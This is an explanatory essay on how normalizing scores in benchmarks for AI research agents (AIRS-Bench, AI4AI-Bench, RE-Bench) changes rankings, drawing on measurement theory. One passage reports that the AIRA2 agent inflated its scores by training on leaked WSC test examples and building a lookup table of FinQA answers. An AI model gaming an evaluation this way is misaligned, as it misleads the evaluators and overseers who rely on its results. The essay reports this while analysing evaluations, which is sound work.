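# How Score Normalization Shapes Conclusions About Automated AI Research Progress

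## From raw results to a normalized score

An AI research agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, write code, run experiments and submit a result. Developers build these agents to automate parts of machine learning research, and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of research tasks with a rule for scoring each one. The tasks in a benchmark rarely share a unit: one may be scored by the number of correct answers, another by the size of a forecasting error, and a third by a program's running time in seconds. To report one number per agent, benchmark designers convert every result to a common scale and average them. This conversion, called score normalization, can determine which agent ranks first and how close the best agent seems to a human researcher.

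### Agents, tasks and runs

An agent of this kind "acts by generating and executing code" (*AI Research Preference Models*, 2026). The language model writes the code, and the software around it, called the scaffold, controls when the model drafts a new program, repairs a broken one or improves one that already works. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, with two scaffolds. The model submitted a valid result in 32.5% of its runs with a scaffold that allowed a single attempt, and in 80% with one that let it search through many candidate programs. A benchmark score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together.

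AIRS-Bench contains 20 tasks from 17 machine learning papers, and each task joins a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one of them the agent must solve short arithmetic word problems. It receives a description of the task, a set of training examples with answers, 300 test questions without answers, and the script that will compute its accuracy. It then has 24 hours and one high-end graphics processor (GPU) to build a solution and write 300 predictions to a file. The best published result on this task, often called the state of the art or SOTA, is an accuracy of 0.942, and the agent does not see that number. Since the outcome varies from one attempt to the next, Lupidi and colleagues ran every agent at least ten times on each task. Across their 14 agents, more than four runs in ten ended without a valid result. (The models date from 2024 and 2025, well behind the current ones.)

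Other benchmarks require a different product. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent four hours on one GPU to rewrite the training algorithm in an existing research repository. The benchmark keeps only the source code, runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours, and scores the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not reach. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the agent in each of 140 tasks to one component of a system, such as an optimizer or a training objective. It supplies at least three strong human-designed methods for comparison and tests the agent's version in at least three settings. All of these procedures produce a **raw score**, a number in the task's own metric.

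### Why raw scores do not average

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Mean absolute error is the average size of a model's errors, in the units of the quantity it predicts. Lower is better, and there is usually no upper limit. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Its best value is 1, and it grows exponentially with the underlying prediction error. Running time can be measured in seconds or any other unit of time.

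The choice of unit alone can change which agent has the higher plain average. For example, one agent might reach an accuracy of 0.90 on one task and a running time of 94 seconds on another, while a second agent reaches 0.60 and 47 seconds. If the times are made negative, so that higher is better on both tasks, the averages are about −47 and −23, and the second agent leads. If the same times are recorded in hours, the averages are about 0.44 and 0.29, and the first agent leads.

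Chi and colleagues call their ten metrics "incommensurable". The metrics include a perplexity, a solve rate and an aesthetic score for images. Some researchers report such results separately. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), for example, lists four agents' results on four outside benchmarks in separate columns, each with its own unit and winner.

Raw scores are not directly comparable across tasks, even when the tasks share a metric. In the AIRS-Bench experiments, an agent reached an accuracy of 0.88 on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, beating the best published result of 0.85. The same accuracy on SICK, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, would have fallen short of the published 0.905.

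### The general formula

The usual remedy is to measure each result against two fixed results on the same task. The **floor** is the result that earns a score of 0. The **reference point** is the result that earns a fixed positive score, usually 1; the best published human result is a common choice. Orient the metric so that higher is better (an error or a running time gets a minus sign), let s be the raw score, and let f be an increasing function, the **transform**. Then

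normalized score = (f(s) − f(floor)) / (f(reference) − f(floor))

If f leaves the raw score unchanged, the formula gives the linear min-max score, which is the share of the raw distance from floor to reference point that the agent covered. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) uses this score and describes it as a position between a trivial baseline and the known frontier. An agent that beats the reference point scores above 1, and one that does worse than the floor scores below 0, unless the designers cut the scale off at 0 and 1. The benchmark's headline figure is the average of these scores over the runs of each task and over the tasks.

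Depending on the formula, the same raw result can score 23%, 60% or 100% above a human solution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model had to speed up a script for fine-tuning a language model. The original script took 300 seconds, a human reference solution took 94, and the model's version took 47. With 300 seconds as the floor and 94 as the reference point, the linear min-max score is 253/206, or 1.23. Taking logarithms of the times first gives 1.60. Google DeepMind calls the result double the human-normalised baseline score, which matches dividing 94 by 47. The min-max formula gives the same ratio when applied to speed instead of time, with a speed of zero as the floor.

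### The choices inside the formula

The transform is the least visible choice. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of a training run, applies no transform. Chi and colleagues leave accuracy rates unchanged but take the logarithm of perplexity. In their example, a submission that lowers perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 closes 71% of the distance to a perfect score of 1 on the raw scale, but 30% on the logarithmic scale. For every task, Lupidi and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the distance to the best possible result.

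Benchmark designers also choose different zero points. Lupidi and colleagues use the worst valid result that any agent in the comparison obtained, Lyu and colleagues use the score of the weakest human-designed method, and Chi and colleagues use the score of a model with no information about the task, such as one that guesses at random. *FML-bench* (2026) uses the score of the unmodified code that the agent receives, and divides the agent's improvement by the metric's whole theoretical range rather than by the distance to a human result.

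The upper end of the scale varies as much. The best published result scores 1 in AIRS-Bench, while the best human-designed method scores only 0.5 in MLS-Bench. In AI4AI-Bench, the theoretical optimum scores 1 and the algorithm that came with the repository scores 0.1. The strongest system in AI4AI-Bench averages 0.250, which is above the existing algorithms on average, but the same score in MLS-Bench would be below the best human method. A normalized score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the floor and the reference point.

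Failed runs also need a score. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 in half of its runs and crashes in the other half. Its average is 0.4 if each crash counts as 0, and 0.8 if the experimenter drops the crashes. Lupidi and colleagues count crashes as 0, so a crash scores the same as the worst valid result. *NatureBench* (2026), whose tasks come from papers in the Nature family of journals, expresses each result as a gap relative to the published one. A result that matches the published one scores 0, and a failure scores −1. Limits on the scale also affect the average. *AgentHPOBench* restricts each task's score to the range from −1 to 1 so that a task with a very small distance between floor and reference point cannot dominate the average, but an agent therefore gets no extra credit for exceeding the reference point.

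The last step is to combine scores across runs and settings. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports both the average over runs, which describes what an agent typically does, and the best of several runs, which describes what it can do with retries. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies mainly on the best. Its evaluators collected 24 runs per task, repeatedly drew samples of 16, and kept the highest score in each sample. They used the mean for one task because the agent cannot see its own scores there and so could not have picked out its best attempt. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings within a task using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a score near zero in one setting pulls the whole task's score toward zero.

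Another option is to ignore the size of differences between scores. *FML-bench* reports how often each agent beats each other agent, alongside its normalized score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, converts scores on research tasks into pass or fail. The pass mark is the average score of human experts who had worked for about eight hours.

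### Two agents, two tasks

An invented example shows how these choices can reverse a ranking. Two tasks both measure accuracy, so their units match. Both have a floor of 0, a reference point of 0.99 and a best possible result of 1. Agent A scores 0.99 on Task 1 and 0.50 on Task 2, while Agent B scores 0.90 and 0.70.

The linear min-max score divides each accuracy by 0.99. The log-distance score uses f(s) = −log₁₀(1 − s), the negative logarithm of the distance from a perfect result. This function is 0 at the floor and 2 at the reference point, so the score is f(s)/2. For example, an accuracy of 0.90 is 0.1 from perfect, which gives f = 1 and a score of 0.50.

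| Score | Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | A | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Raw accuracy | B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Linear min-max | A | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Linear min-max | B | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Log-distance | A | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Log-distance | B | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Agent B leads 0.81 to 0.75 on the linear score, but agent A leads 0.58 to 0.38 on the log-distance score. The agents tie if one counts only wins, because each wins one task.

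The reversal occurs because the scales weight improvements differently. In percentage points, B has the larger advantage, since it leads by 20 points on Task 2 while A leads by only 9 on Task 1. By the ratio of errors, A has the much larger advantage. On Task 1, A makes 1 error per 100 questions and B makes 10, a tenfold difference. On Task 2, B makes 30 errors per 100 and A makes 50, less than a twofold difference. Neither reading is a mistake. Choosing between them requires deciding whether eliminating the last few errors on a nearly solved task matters more than eliminating many errors on a half-solved one, and the four accuracies can't settle that.

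The choice of scale also changes how close an agent appears to the human reference point. Agent B appears to be four fifths of the way there on the linear scale but less than two fifths on the log-distance scale. Someone could use the same results to argue that agents have nearly caught up with researchers or that they have a long way to go.

### Who relies on the figures

Companies, evaluators and governments use scores like these to judge how close AI is to automating AI research. Governments also publish such measurements. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers AI capabilities more broadly and aims to give officials, industry and the public a shared picture of them. It states that performance in some areas doubles every eight months.

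Google uses these scores in a formal safety procedure. It has defined a capability level at which a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It has also set a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. To measure how close a model is, Google DeepMind runs it on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, leaving out two that need internet access. It then normalizes the scores to a human-written solution. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and judged the newer model to be still below the alert threshold. The model card does not give a number for the threshold, but Google evidently does not treat an average above 1 as parity with its researchers.

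The script whose running time fell from 300 seconds to 47 comes from one of the tasks behind that 1.27 average. If the average gives equal weight to the five tasks that Google used for Gemini 3 Pro, and this task's score was 2, then scoring the task by the logarithm of running time would lower the average to 1.19. Scoring it by running time itself would lower the average to 1.12. Gemini 3 Pro's 1.04 would also change, by an amount that depends on the running time it achieved on this task.

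## Which statements survive a change of scale

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second script scores 1.23 on plain running time and 1.60 on the logarithm of running time. It beats the human engineer's 94-second script on both scales. Changing the scale changes the size of the score but not the order of the two scripts. The representational theory of measurement, which psychologists and philosophers developed in the twentieth century, provides a test for whether a statement depends on the choice of scale.

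### Types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, which used as its example a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped build. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that they were really disagreeing about what "measurement" meant. He defined it as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, and the type determines which conclusions we can draw from the numbers.

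Length is the standard example. Anyone can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. A scale of length gives longer rods larger numbers, and gives two joined rods the sum of their numbers. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed the general theory in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). *Representational Measurement Theory*, by Luce and Suppes, summarizes it as two problems. The existence problem is to prove that numbers can represent the observed relations. For length, the proof requires, among other things, that if a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c, and that it make no difference which rod comes first when two are joined. The uniqueness problem is to find every other assignment of numbers that would represent the relations equally well.

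Any two valid scales of length differ only by a constant factor, as meters and feet do. Multiplying by a positive constant is therefore a **permissible transformation** of length, a change of numbers that keeps all the information in the measurement. Squaring is not permissible because it keeps the order of lengths but not their sums. Rods of 2 and 3 meters laid end to end measure 5 meters, but the squares of 2 and 3 add up to 13, while the square of 5 is 25.

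Stevens distinguished four types of scale by their permissible transformations. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) added the absolute scale for counts, because counting fixes both the unit and the zero.

| Scale type | Permissible transformations | Everyday example | Example from an agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabeling | Numbers on football shirts | Numbers that identify tasks |
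| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Grades of poor, fair or good for a report |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | The date and time at which a run ended |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | Length | Running time |
| Absolute | None except x → x | Number of people in a room | Number of correct answers |

Fewer transformations are permissible toward the bottom of the table, so the numbers there carry more information.

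Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement **meaningful** if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. Suppose the maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and 110 today. Today's reading is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius the readings are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore not meaningful. Converting to Celsius does not change the ratio of two temperature differences, however. If three days' readings are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

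The test applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. The statement that January's average temperature was higher than February's is meaningful, even though computing an average involves adding temperatures, because moving the scale's zero shifts both averages equally. But moving the zero can change whether two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's, so that comparison is not meaningful.

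A statement can be meaningful even if it is false. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr give the example "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. Naming the scale doesn't make a statement more informative. "The ratio is 1.10 in degrees Fahrenheit" is true, but Suppes and Zinnes note that it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. Similarly, many benchmark averages are true once the formula is stated, but the reader still can't tell how much of the result comes from the agents and how much from the formula.

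### Four claims about agents

"Agent A beats agent B on this task" needs only an ordinal scale. Comparing agents by accuracy or by its logarithm always gives the same winner. The claim fails when the numbers are only labels. If a log file records a crash as 1 and a timeout as 2, the agent with the higher number has not done better, and swapping the codes would reverse the order.

The claim can also fail when a task produces several numbers. In MLS-Bench, for example, A may beat B in one of a task's settings and lose in another. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, observes that two combinations of ordered categories have no inherent order when each is higher than the other in some position. Whether A beats B on such a task depends on the designers' rule for combining the settings.

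The claim "A gained more than B" compares two differences, so it generally needs an interval scale. (Strictly, it only needs a scale whose permissible transformations all preserve the order of differences, which Suppes and Zinnes call hyperordinal.) In Google's task, the human engineer cut the original script's running time from 300 seconds to 94, saving 206 seconds, and the model's version is 47 seconds faster than the human's. Measured in seconds, the human's improvement is more than four times as large as the model's. But the three scripts complete 12, 38 and 77 runs per hour. On that scale the human added 26 runs per hour and the model another 38, so the model's improvement is larger. Claims that progress is accelerating have the same structure, because they compare gains from different periods.

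"A is twice as good as B" makes sense only on a ratio scale, where the zero point isn't arbitrary. Suppose A answers 80% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test correctly, and B answers 40%. A's accuracy is twice B's. But random guessing would get 25% on average, and A beats that by 55 points while B beats it by 15, which makes A about 3.7 times as good. If we count errors instead, B makes three times as many as A.

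Min-max normalization removes some of this arbitrariness. If someone replaces every raw score s by as + b, with a positive, the linear min-max score stays the same:

((as + b) − (a·floor + b)) / ((a·reference + b) − (a·floor + b)) = (s − floor) / (reference − floor)

The constant b cancels in each difference, and a cancels in the ratio. "The agent covered 80% of the distance from floor to reference point" is therefore meaningful on an interval scale, whether a benchmark records running time in seconds or hours. "A's normalized score is twice B's" still depends on the choice of floor, as the multiple-choice test shows. Normalized scores can also still change under a nonlinear transform, such as a logarithm.

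"A is better on average" involves several tasks at once, and each may have its own unit and zero. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two agents' scores on task i, and suppose that the task permits replacing any score x by αᵢx + βᵢ, with αᵢ positive. Over n tasks, the difference between the agents' averages becomes

(1/n) Σ αᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

The comparison no longer depends on the zeros βᵢ, but it still depends on the units αᵢ. If agent A leads on some tasks and agent B on others, either can have the higher average, depending on the units chosen. Comparing averages therefore requires an interval scale with a common unit, though not a common zero. Normalization sets that unit by convention, counting the distance from floor to reference point as 1 on every task, whether or not those distances are equal amounts of the same quantity.

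A common unit is not enough if the scale is only ordinal. Mean squared error and its square root, both common measures of forecasting error, always rank two forecasts of the same data identically, but averaging scores based on them can produce different winners. Suppose two tasks each have a floor of 10 in root mean squared error and a reference point of 0. Forecaster A has errors of 1 and 8, and forecaster B has errors of 5 and 5. The linear min-max scores average 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B. If the benchmark reports mean squared error instead, the floor becomes 100 and the same forecasts average 0.68 for A and 0.75 for B.

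### Seconds, errors and research ability

Whether a claim of this kind holds depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure. Duration in seconds is on a ratio scale. The number of wrong answers on a fixed test is on an absolute scale, and the error rate derived from it also has a natural zero. "The model's script takes half as long as the engineer's" is therefore meaningful without a theory of intelligence. "The model is twice as good a research engineer" concerns a different attribute, and timing measurements do not show that this attribute has a ratio scale or even an interval scale.

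Moffat makes the same distinction with a cycling race. The last kilometer is as long as the first, but it may take more energy and mental resilience, which can't be measured in kilometers. Similarly, lowering an error rate from 31% to 30% removes as many errors as lowering it from 2% to 1%, but the two improvements may require very different amounts of research skill.

An interval scale of research ability requires a way to establish that two improvements are equal. Thermometer makers marked off equal steps of temperature by equal expansions in volume. Stevens insisted that such a procedure need not involve physically adding things together, so research ability does not have to be physically additive to have an interval scale. But a transform, a floor and a reference point do not establish that two improvements are equal. Hours of expert work or money might, if researchers could establish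 how much of either each improvement is worth.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of people. Stevens regarded intelligence tests as ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales. Luce and Suppes exclude ability testing from their survey because testers count correct answers and rescale the counts without stating any axioms about the ability. Suppes and Zinnes call mental tests "pseudopointer" instruments because they give a reading, as a kitchen scale does, but nobody has checked the reading against an established scale. Suppes and Zinnes still hesitate to call such instruments useless, given how widely psychologists rely on them.

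Until someone supplies the missing procedure, a raw score is at most an ordinal measure of research ability, and any increasing transform of it is equally legitimate. Such a transform preserves the order of scores, so "A beats B on this task" still holds as a claim about ability, but claims about gains, ratios and averages need further support.

### Are the rules binding?

Stevens allowed some leeway in his own rules. He wrote that, strictly speaking, psychologists should not compute means from ordinal scales. But he conceded that doing so often leads to "fruitful results" and that outlawing it would probably serve no purpose. He asked only for caution, especially about conclusions.

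Others rejected the rules outright. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine, and the freshman team complains that its 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician averages the numbers despite the professor's protest that they are only labels and can't be averaged, arguing that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The freshmen's mean is 50.3, while all the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16. Whatever the shape of the distribution, random draws of 1,600 would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, so someone has probably tampered with the machine.

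Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, accept the statistician's conclusion but deny that it refutes Stevens. The numbers are labels for the players, but the freshmen's complaint is about the machine. Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that the mean measures the machine's bias toward low or high numbers, and that this bias lies on an interval scale. The calculation therefore follows Stevens's rule.

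Much the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose that agent A's runs on a task average 0.62 and agent B's average 0.55. A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a gap this large if both agents' results came from the same distribution. If it almost never would, the agents differ, whatever the scores measure, because no increasing transform can make two different distributions identical. The test does not show that A is the better researcher on average, because if A's results are more spread out than B's, a transform that stretches the lower end of the scale may put B's mean ahead. Lord's argument justifies the significance test, but comparing the agents' ability still requires an interval scale.

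Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that the scale type of data depends on the question being asked. They describe a reception where guests received consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door, and number 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own ticket, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. She had used it first as a label and then as a count. Likewise, 270 correct answers out of 300 can serve as a count, as a score to compare with the best published result, and, given enough assumptions, as a measure of how close an agent is to human researchers.

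Velleman and Wilkinson also show that percentages don't fit neatly into any of Stevens's types, because they have limits at both ends. For example, an accuracy of 0.6 can't double, but the corresponding error rate of 0.4 can keep halving indefinitely. Even when the scale type is clear, it may not determine which conclusion to draw. The duration and speed of a process both have valid interval scales, but statistics computed from them can differ, as they did for Google's script.

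They advise analyzing the data freely, then checking whether the data can plausibly support the scale that the conclusion requires. This seems right for benchmarks. Averaging normalized scores is harmless in itself and may reveal a pattern worth investigating. The check becomes necessary when someone concludes from the average that agents have covered most of the distance to human researchers.

Another objection is that the scale types are too rigid. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey, who argued that analysts throw away information if they treat a slightly miscalibrated interval scale as ordinal. Suppes and Zinnes similarly allow for scales that approximate an interval scale within a known margin.

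How much this helps depends on how far the plausible scales diverge. An agent with a 35% error rate is halfway from 40% to 30% in percentage points and 46% of the way on a logarithmic scale, so the choice of scale hardly matters. An agent with a 25.5% error rate is halfway from 50% to 1% in percentage points, but only 17% of the way on a logarithmic scale. Tukey's defense therefore works for agents with similar results, but not for a benchmark on which agents range from half right to nearly perfect.

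### The dispute over search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have recently debated the same issue. They score the list of results an engine returns for each query, then average over queries much as benchmark designers average over tasks. One of their measures, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, or 0 if no relevant result appears. A drop from first place to second therefore lowers the score by 0.5, the same as a drop from second place to no relevant result at all.

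Ferrante and colleagues (2021) argue that interval scales must have equal steps, that many retrieval measures lack them, and that comparing averages on those measures is therefore not meaningful. They propose generating every possible list of results, sorting the lists by the measure, and replacing each score with its list's place in that order. Applying this method to data from past evaluations changed, on average, 25% of the decisions about which search engines differed significantly.

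Moffat replies that unequal steps are legitimate if some external reality fixes them. In his example, a university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the raises are unequal, but if ten professors cost $8,250 in total, their average salary is $825, and the provost can use that figure without worrying about scale types. Suppose market research shows users would pay one cent for a list with a relevant result in first place, half a cent if it comes second, a third of a cent if it comes third, and so on. The average reciprocal rank is then the average revenue per query in cents. Equal steps would make a fall from position 99 to 100 as serious as a fall from 1 to 2, which few users would accept.

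Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, answer that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not turn them into an interval scale. For them, meaningfulness is the invariance of a statement, regardless of whether the numbers make sense to somebody. They hold that the axioms for an interval scale require equally spaced steps, and that the professors' salaries are not equally spaced, so nobody may take their mean.

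That last conclusion is hard to accept. A dollar is the same amount everywhere on the pay scale, whether or not any professor earns $925, just as Celsius remains an interval scale in a week when the temperature jumps from 10 degrees to 15. Stevens required equal units, which does not mean that the observed values must be evenly spaced. But Moffat's defense holds only if something outside the measurement fixes the values, as the pay scale does, and if people who choose the values themselves do so before they see the results.

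Agent benchmarks meet these conditions only in part. A company that rents GPUs by the second saves money in proportion to the seconds saved, so it has an external reason to score running time linearly. A company that owns a fixed number of GPUs and wants as many runs as possible has an equally good reason to score speed. Neither reason helps measure how far a model has advanced as a researcher. Averaging across tasks also requires an exchange rate between units such as seconds and misread pronouns, and the floors and reference points set that rate, rather than any market. In AIRS-Bench, the floor also comes from the agents' own results, so the scale is unknown until those results are in.

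Ranking the possible results and spacing them equally does not resolve the problem either. On a test of 300 questions, the possible accuracies are 0, 1/300, 2/300 and so on, which are already evenly spaced, so the procedure would leave accuracy unchanged. It would also turn log-distance scores back into accuracy, because both scales put results in the same order. Every additional correct answer would then count equally, even though the two scales differ precisely in how much weight they give the last few. Running time has no finite list of possible results to sort. Designers could sort the observed times instead, but each agent's score would then depend on which other agents were in the panel.

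Stephen Robertson, a retrieval researcher whom Ferrante and colleagues quote in their 2021 paper, proposed the more modest approach of checking whether conclusions hold under different transformations of a measure. Those that do are robust, while those that an easily found transformation reverses depend on the assumption of equal intervals. When he compared the arithmetic and geometric means of the same precision scores, a technique called blind feedback improved search results by the first and worsened them by the second. Robertson wrote that if there is no particular reason to believe that any version of a measure is an interval scale, then all versions are equally valid, and "if they differ, it is because they measure different things". Of the two invented agents, A has accuracies of 0.99 and 0.50, and B has 0.90 and 0.70. "A beats B on Task 1" passes Robertson's check, but "B is better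 on average" fails because averaging the logarithms of the errors reverses it.

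## Choosing how to transform a task's raw metric

A benchmark designer who wants a single average per agent has to choose one transform f for each task, even if another would reverse the ranking. Some designers use the raw score. Others take its logarithm, divide the agent's gain by a baseline, or rescale the scores so that the best human method gets a chosen value. The same result can score two or more times as high under one method as under another.

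### Leaving the raw score unchanged

The simplest transform is the identity, f(s) = s, which gives the linear min-max score. On AIRS-Bench's arithmetic word problems, the floor is 0 and the best published accuracy is 0.942, so an agent with an accuracy of 0.471 scores 0.471/0.942 = 0.50.

Lupidi and colleagues call this score simple and interpretable, and report results on it alongside their preferred logarithmic scale. They object that equal steps in the raw score may not reflect equal progress if the metric is "highly non-linear" or if results are already close to perfect.

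The identity also works badly for errors that have no upper limit. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) tested an agent of the same name on AIRS-Bench, with eight GPUs and about 72 hours per task. On a web traffic forecasting task, the best published error is 0.622, and AIRA2's best run had an error of about 472 billion. That run's published log-distance score is 0.188, which implies a floor of roughly 3 × 10¹⁴. With the same floor, its linear score would be 0.998. A forecast with some 760 billion times the published error would count as almost equal to the published one, because the worst run's error was hundreds of times larger still.

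### The distance to a perfect result

The log-distance score counts ratios of error instead. Its transform is

f(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|

where s_opt is the best possible result, such as 1 for accuracy or 0 for a forecasting error. The function rises by 1 whenever the remaining distance shrinks tenfold, so an improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 counts exactly as much as one from 0.99 to 0.999. Lupidi and colleagues call it the "march of 9s" transform. They take the phrase from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who popularized it as a description of the engineering effort needed to make AI systems more reliable.

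On the arithmetic task, f is 0 at the floor and −log₁₀(0.058) = 1.237 at the published accuracy of 0.942. At an accuracy of 0.471, it is −log₁₀(0.529) = 0.277. The normalized score is therefore 0.277/1.237, or about 0.22, compared with 0.50 on the linear scale. To score 0.50 by log-distance, the agent would need an accuracy of 0.759.

On the log-distance scale, each correct answer adds more to the score than the one before. An agent between the floor and the reference point has made only the smaller gains, so it always scores lower than it would on the linear scale, while an agent past the reference point scores higher. Log-distance therefore widens the apparent gap between an agent and the best human result, whether the agent trails or beats it. In the AIRS-Bench experiments, none of the 20 tasks had a higher average score by log-distance than on the linear scale. The largest difference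 was on a task of predicting how far a molecule's electrons extend, where the average was 0.32 by log-distance and 0.68 on the linear scale.

Readers can easily confuse a ratio of accuracies with a log-distance score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that AIRA2 reached 93.9% of the best published accuracy at predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and their results table gives the same run a log-distance score of 85.1 out of 100. On the arithmetic problems, the two figures are 99.4% and 96.9.

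The choice of transform matters little when results are far from perfect. On a code generation task where the best published score is 0.187, AIRA2's best run reached 0.281, which is 1.50 on the linear scale and 1.59 by log-distance. Near a perfect result, log-distance magnifies random variation along with real differences. If a system has a true accuracy of 0.942, the random selection of 300 test questions shifts its measured accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points (one standard error). This changes the normalized score by 0.014 on the linear scale, but by about 0.08 by log-distance.

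Log-distance also requires the designer to know the best possible result. In the ELI5 task, agents write answers to open-ended questions, and the metric measures how many words each answer shares with a human-written one. A perfect score of 1 would require reproducing the human's choice of words, which a good answer doesn't need to do. The best published score is 0.269. With 1 as the best possible result, AIRA2's best run, at 0.252, has a log-distance score of 0.93. If the highest realistic score were 0.30 and the designer used that instead, the same run would score 0.81.

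### Perfect scores become infinite

The negative logarithm of the distance to a perfect result grows without limit as that distance approaches zero. On the arithmetic task, an agent that makes two mistakes in 300 questions scores 1.76, one that makes a single mistake scores 2.00, and one that makes none has an infinite score.

This happened to AIRA2 on WSC, which tests whether a system can work out what pronouns refer to, and on FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say that infinite scores usually come from "unfair solutions". They audited the code by hand and found that AIRA2 had downloaded WSC examples that were in the test set and trained on them. On FinQA, one run downloaded the dataset's original repository and built a lookup table of the correct answers. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 tasks, and the audit raised concerns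 about five of those.

On FinQA, one such run made AIRA2's mean normalized score infinite, and any average over tasks that included this score would be infinite too. AIRA2's four runs had a mean accuracy of 0.671, well below the published 0.780, and the three that weren't perfect must have averaged about 0.56. On the linear scale, the four runs average 0.86. The leaked answers still inflate that figure, but by a limited amount.

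A designer could avoid infinite scores by capping the score or by treating a perfect result as half a mistake. On the arithmetic task, half a mistake would give a score of 2.25 with 300 questions and 3.06 with 3,000, so a perfect result would score higher on a longer test.

The stretching begins well before a perfect score. On Winogrande, another pronoun task, the best published accuracy is 0.854, and an older agent built on GPT-5 reached 0.915. AIRA2's own best run was marginally lower. The GPT-5 agent's published score is 131.5, where 100 is the human result. The table of results omits the floor, but solving the log-distance formula for it gives an accuracy of about 0.19. With that inferred floor, the linear score is

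(0.915 − 0.19) / (0.854 − 0.19) = 1.09

or 109 on the published scale. (The exact floor hardly matters here, since any value from 0.15 to 0.25 gives 109 or 110.) The agent went either 9% or nearly a third further than the best published method, depending on the transform.

### The logarithm of perplexity

Perplexity needs a different logarithm because of how it is defined. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 53.4 means the model typically gave the right word a probability of 1/53.4, or 1.9%. At a perplexity of 16.2, the probability is 6.2%.

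These two values come from the AI4AI-Bench submission that closes 71% of the distance to a perfect score on the raw scale but only 30% on the logarithmic scale. The task, set by Chi and colleagues, is to remove weights from a language model while damaging it as little as possible, and the repository's own algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4. The submission lowers cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of perplexity, from 3.98 to 2.79 nats. The best possible cross-entropy is 0, so the submission closes 1.19/3.98, or 30%, of the distance.

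Chi and colleagues call 30% the correct figure, and their argument is sound within their benchmark. Another of their tasks, molecule generation, already uses negative log-likelihood as its metric, which is the same kind of quantity as cross-entropy. Without the logarithm, two equal improvements in likelihood would get different scores just because one research community reports the exponential and the other doesn't.

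The difference is large enough to affect comparisons between agents. AI4AI-Bench gives the existing algorithm 0.1 and a perfect result 1, so the submission scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.37. Without the logarithm it would score 0.74, which would raise an agent's average over the ten tasks by 0.037. That is more than twice the 0.017 gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which rank second and third in the benchmark.

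Taking the logarithm of perplexity gives a perfect model a finite score, because a perfect perplexity is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Log-distance would take the logarithm of the difference between the perplexity and 1, which has no finite value when the perplexity is 1.

### Percentage gain over a baseline

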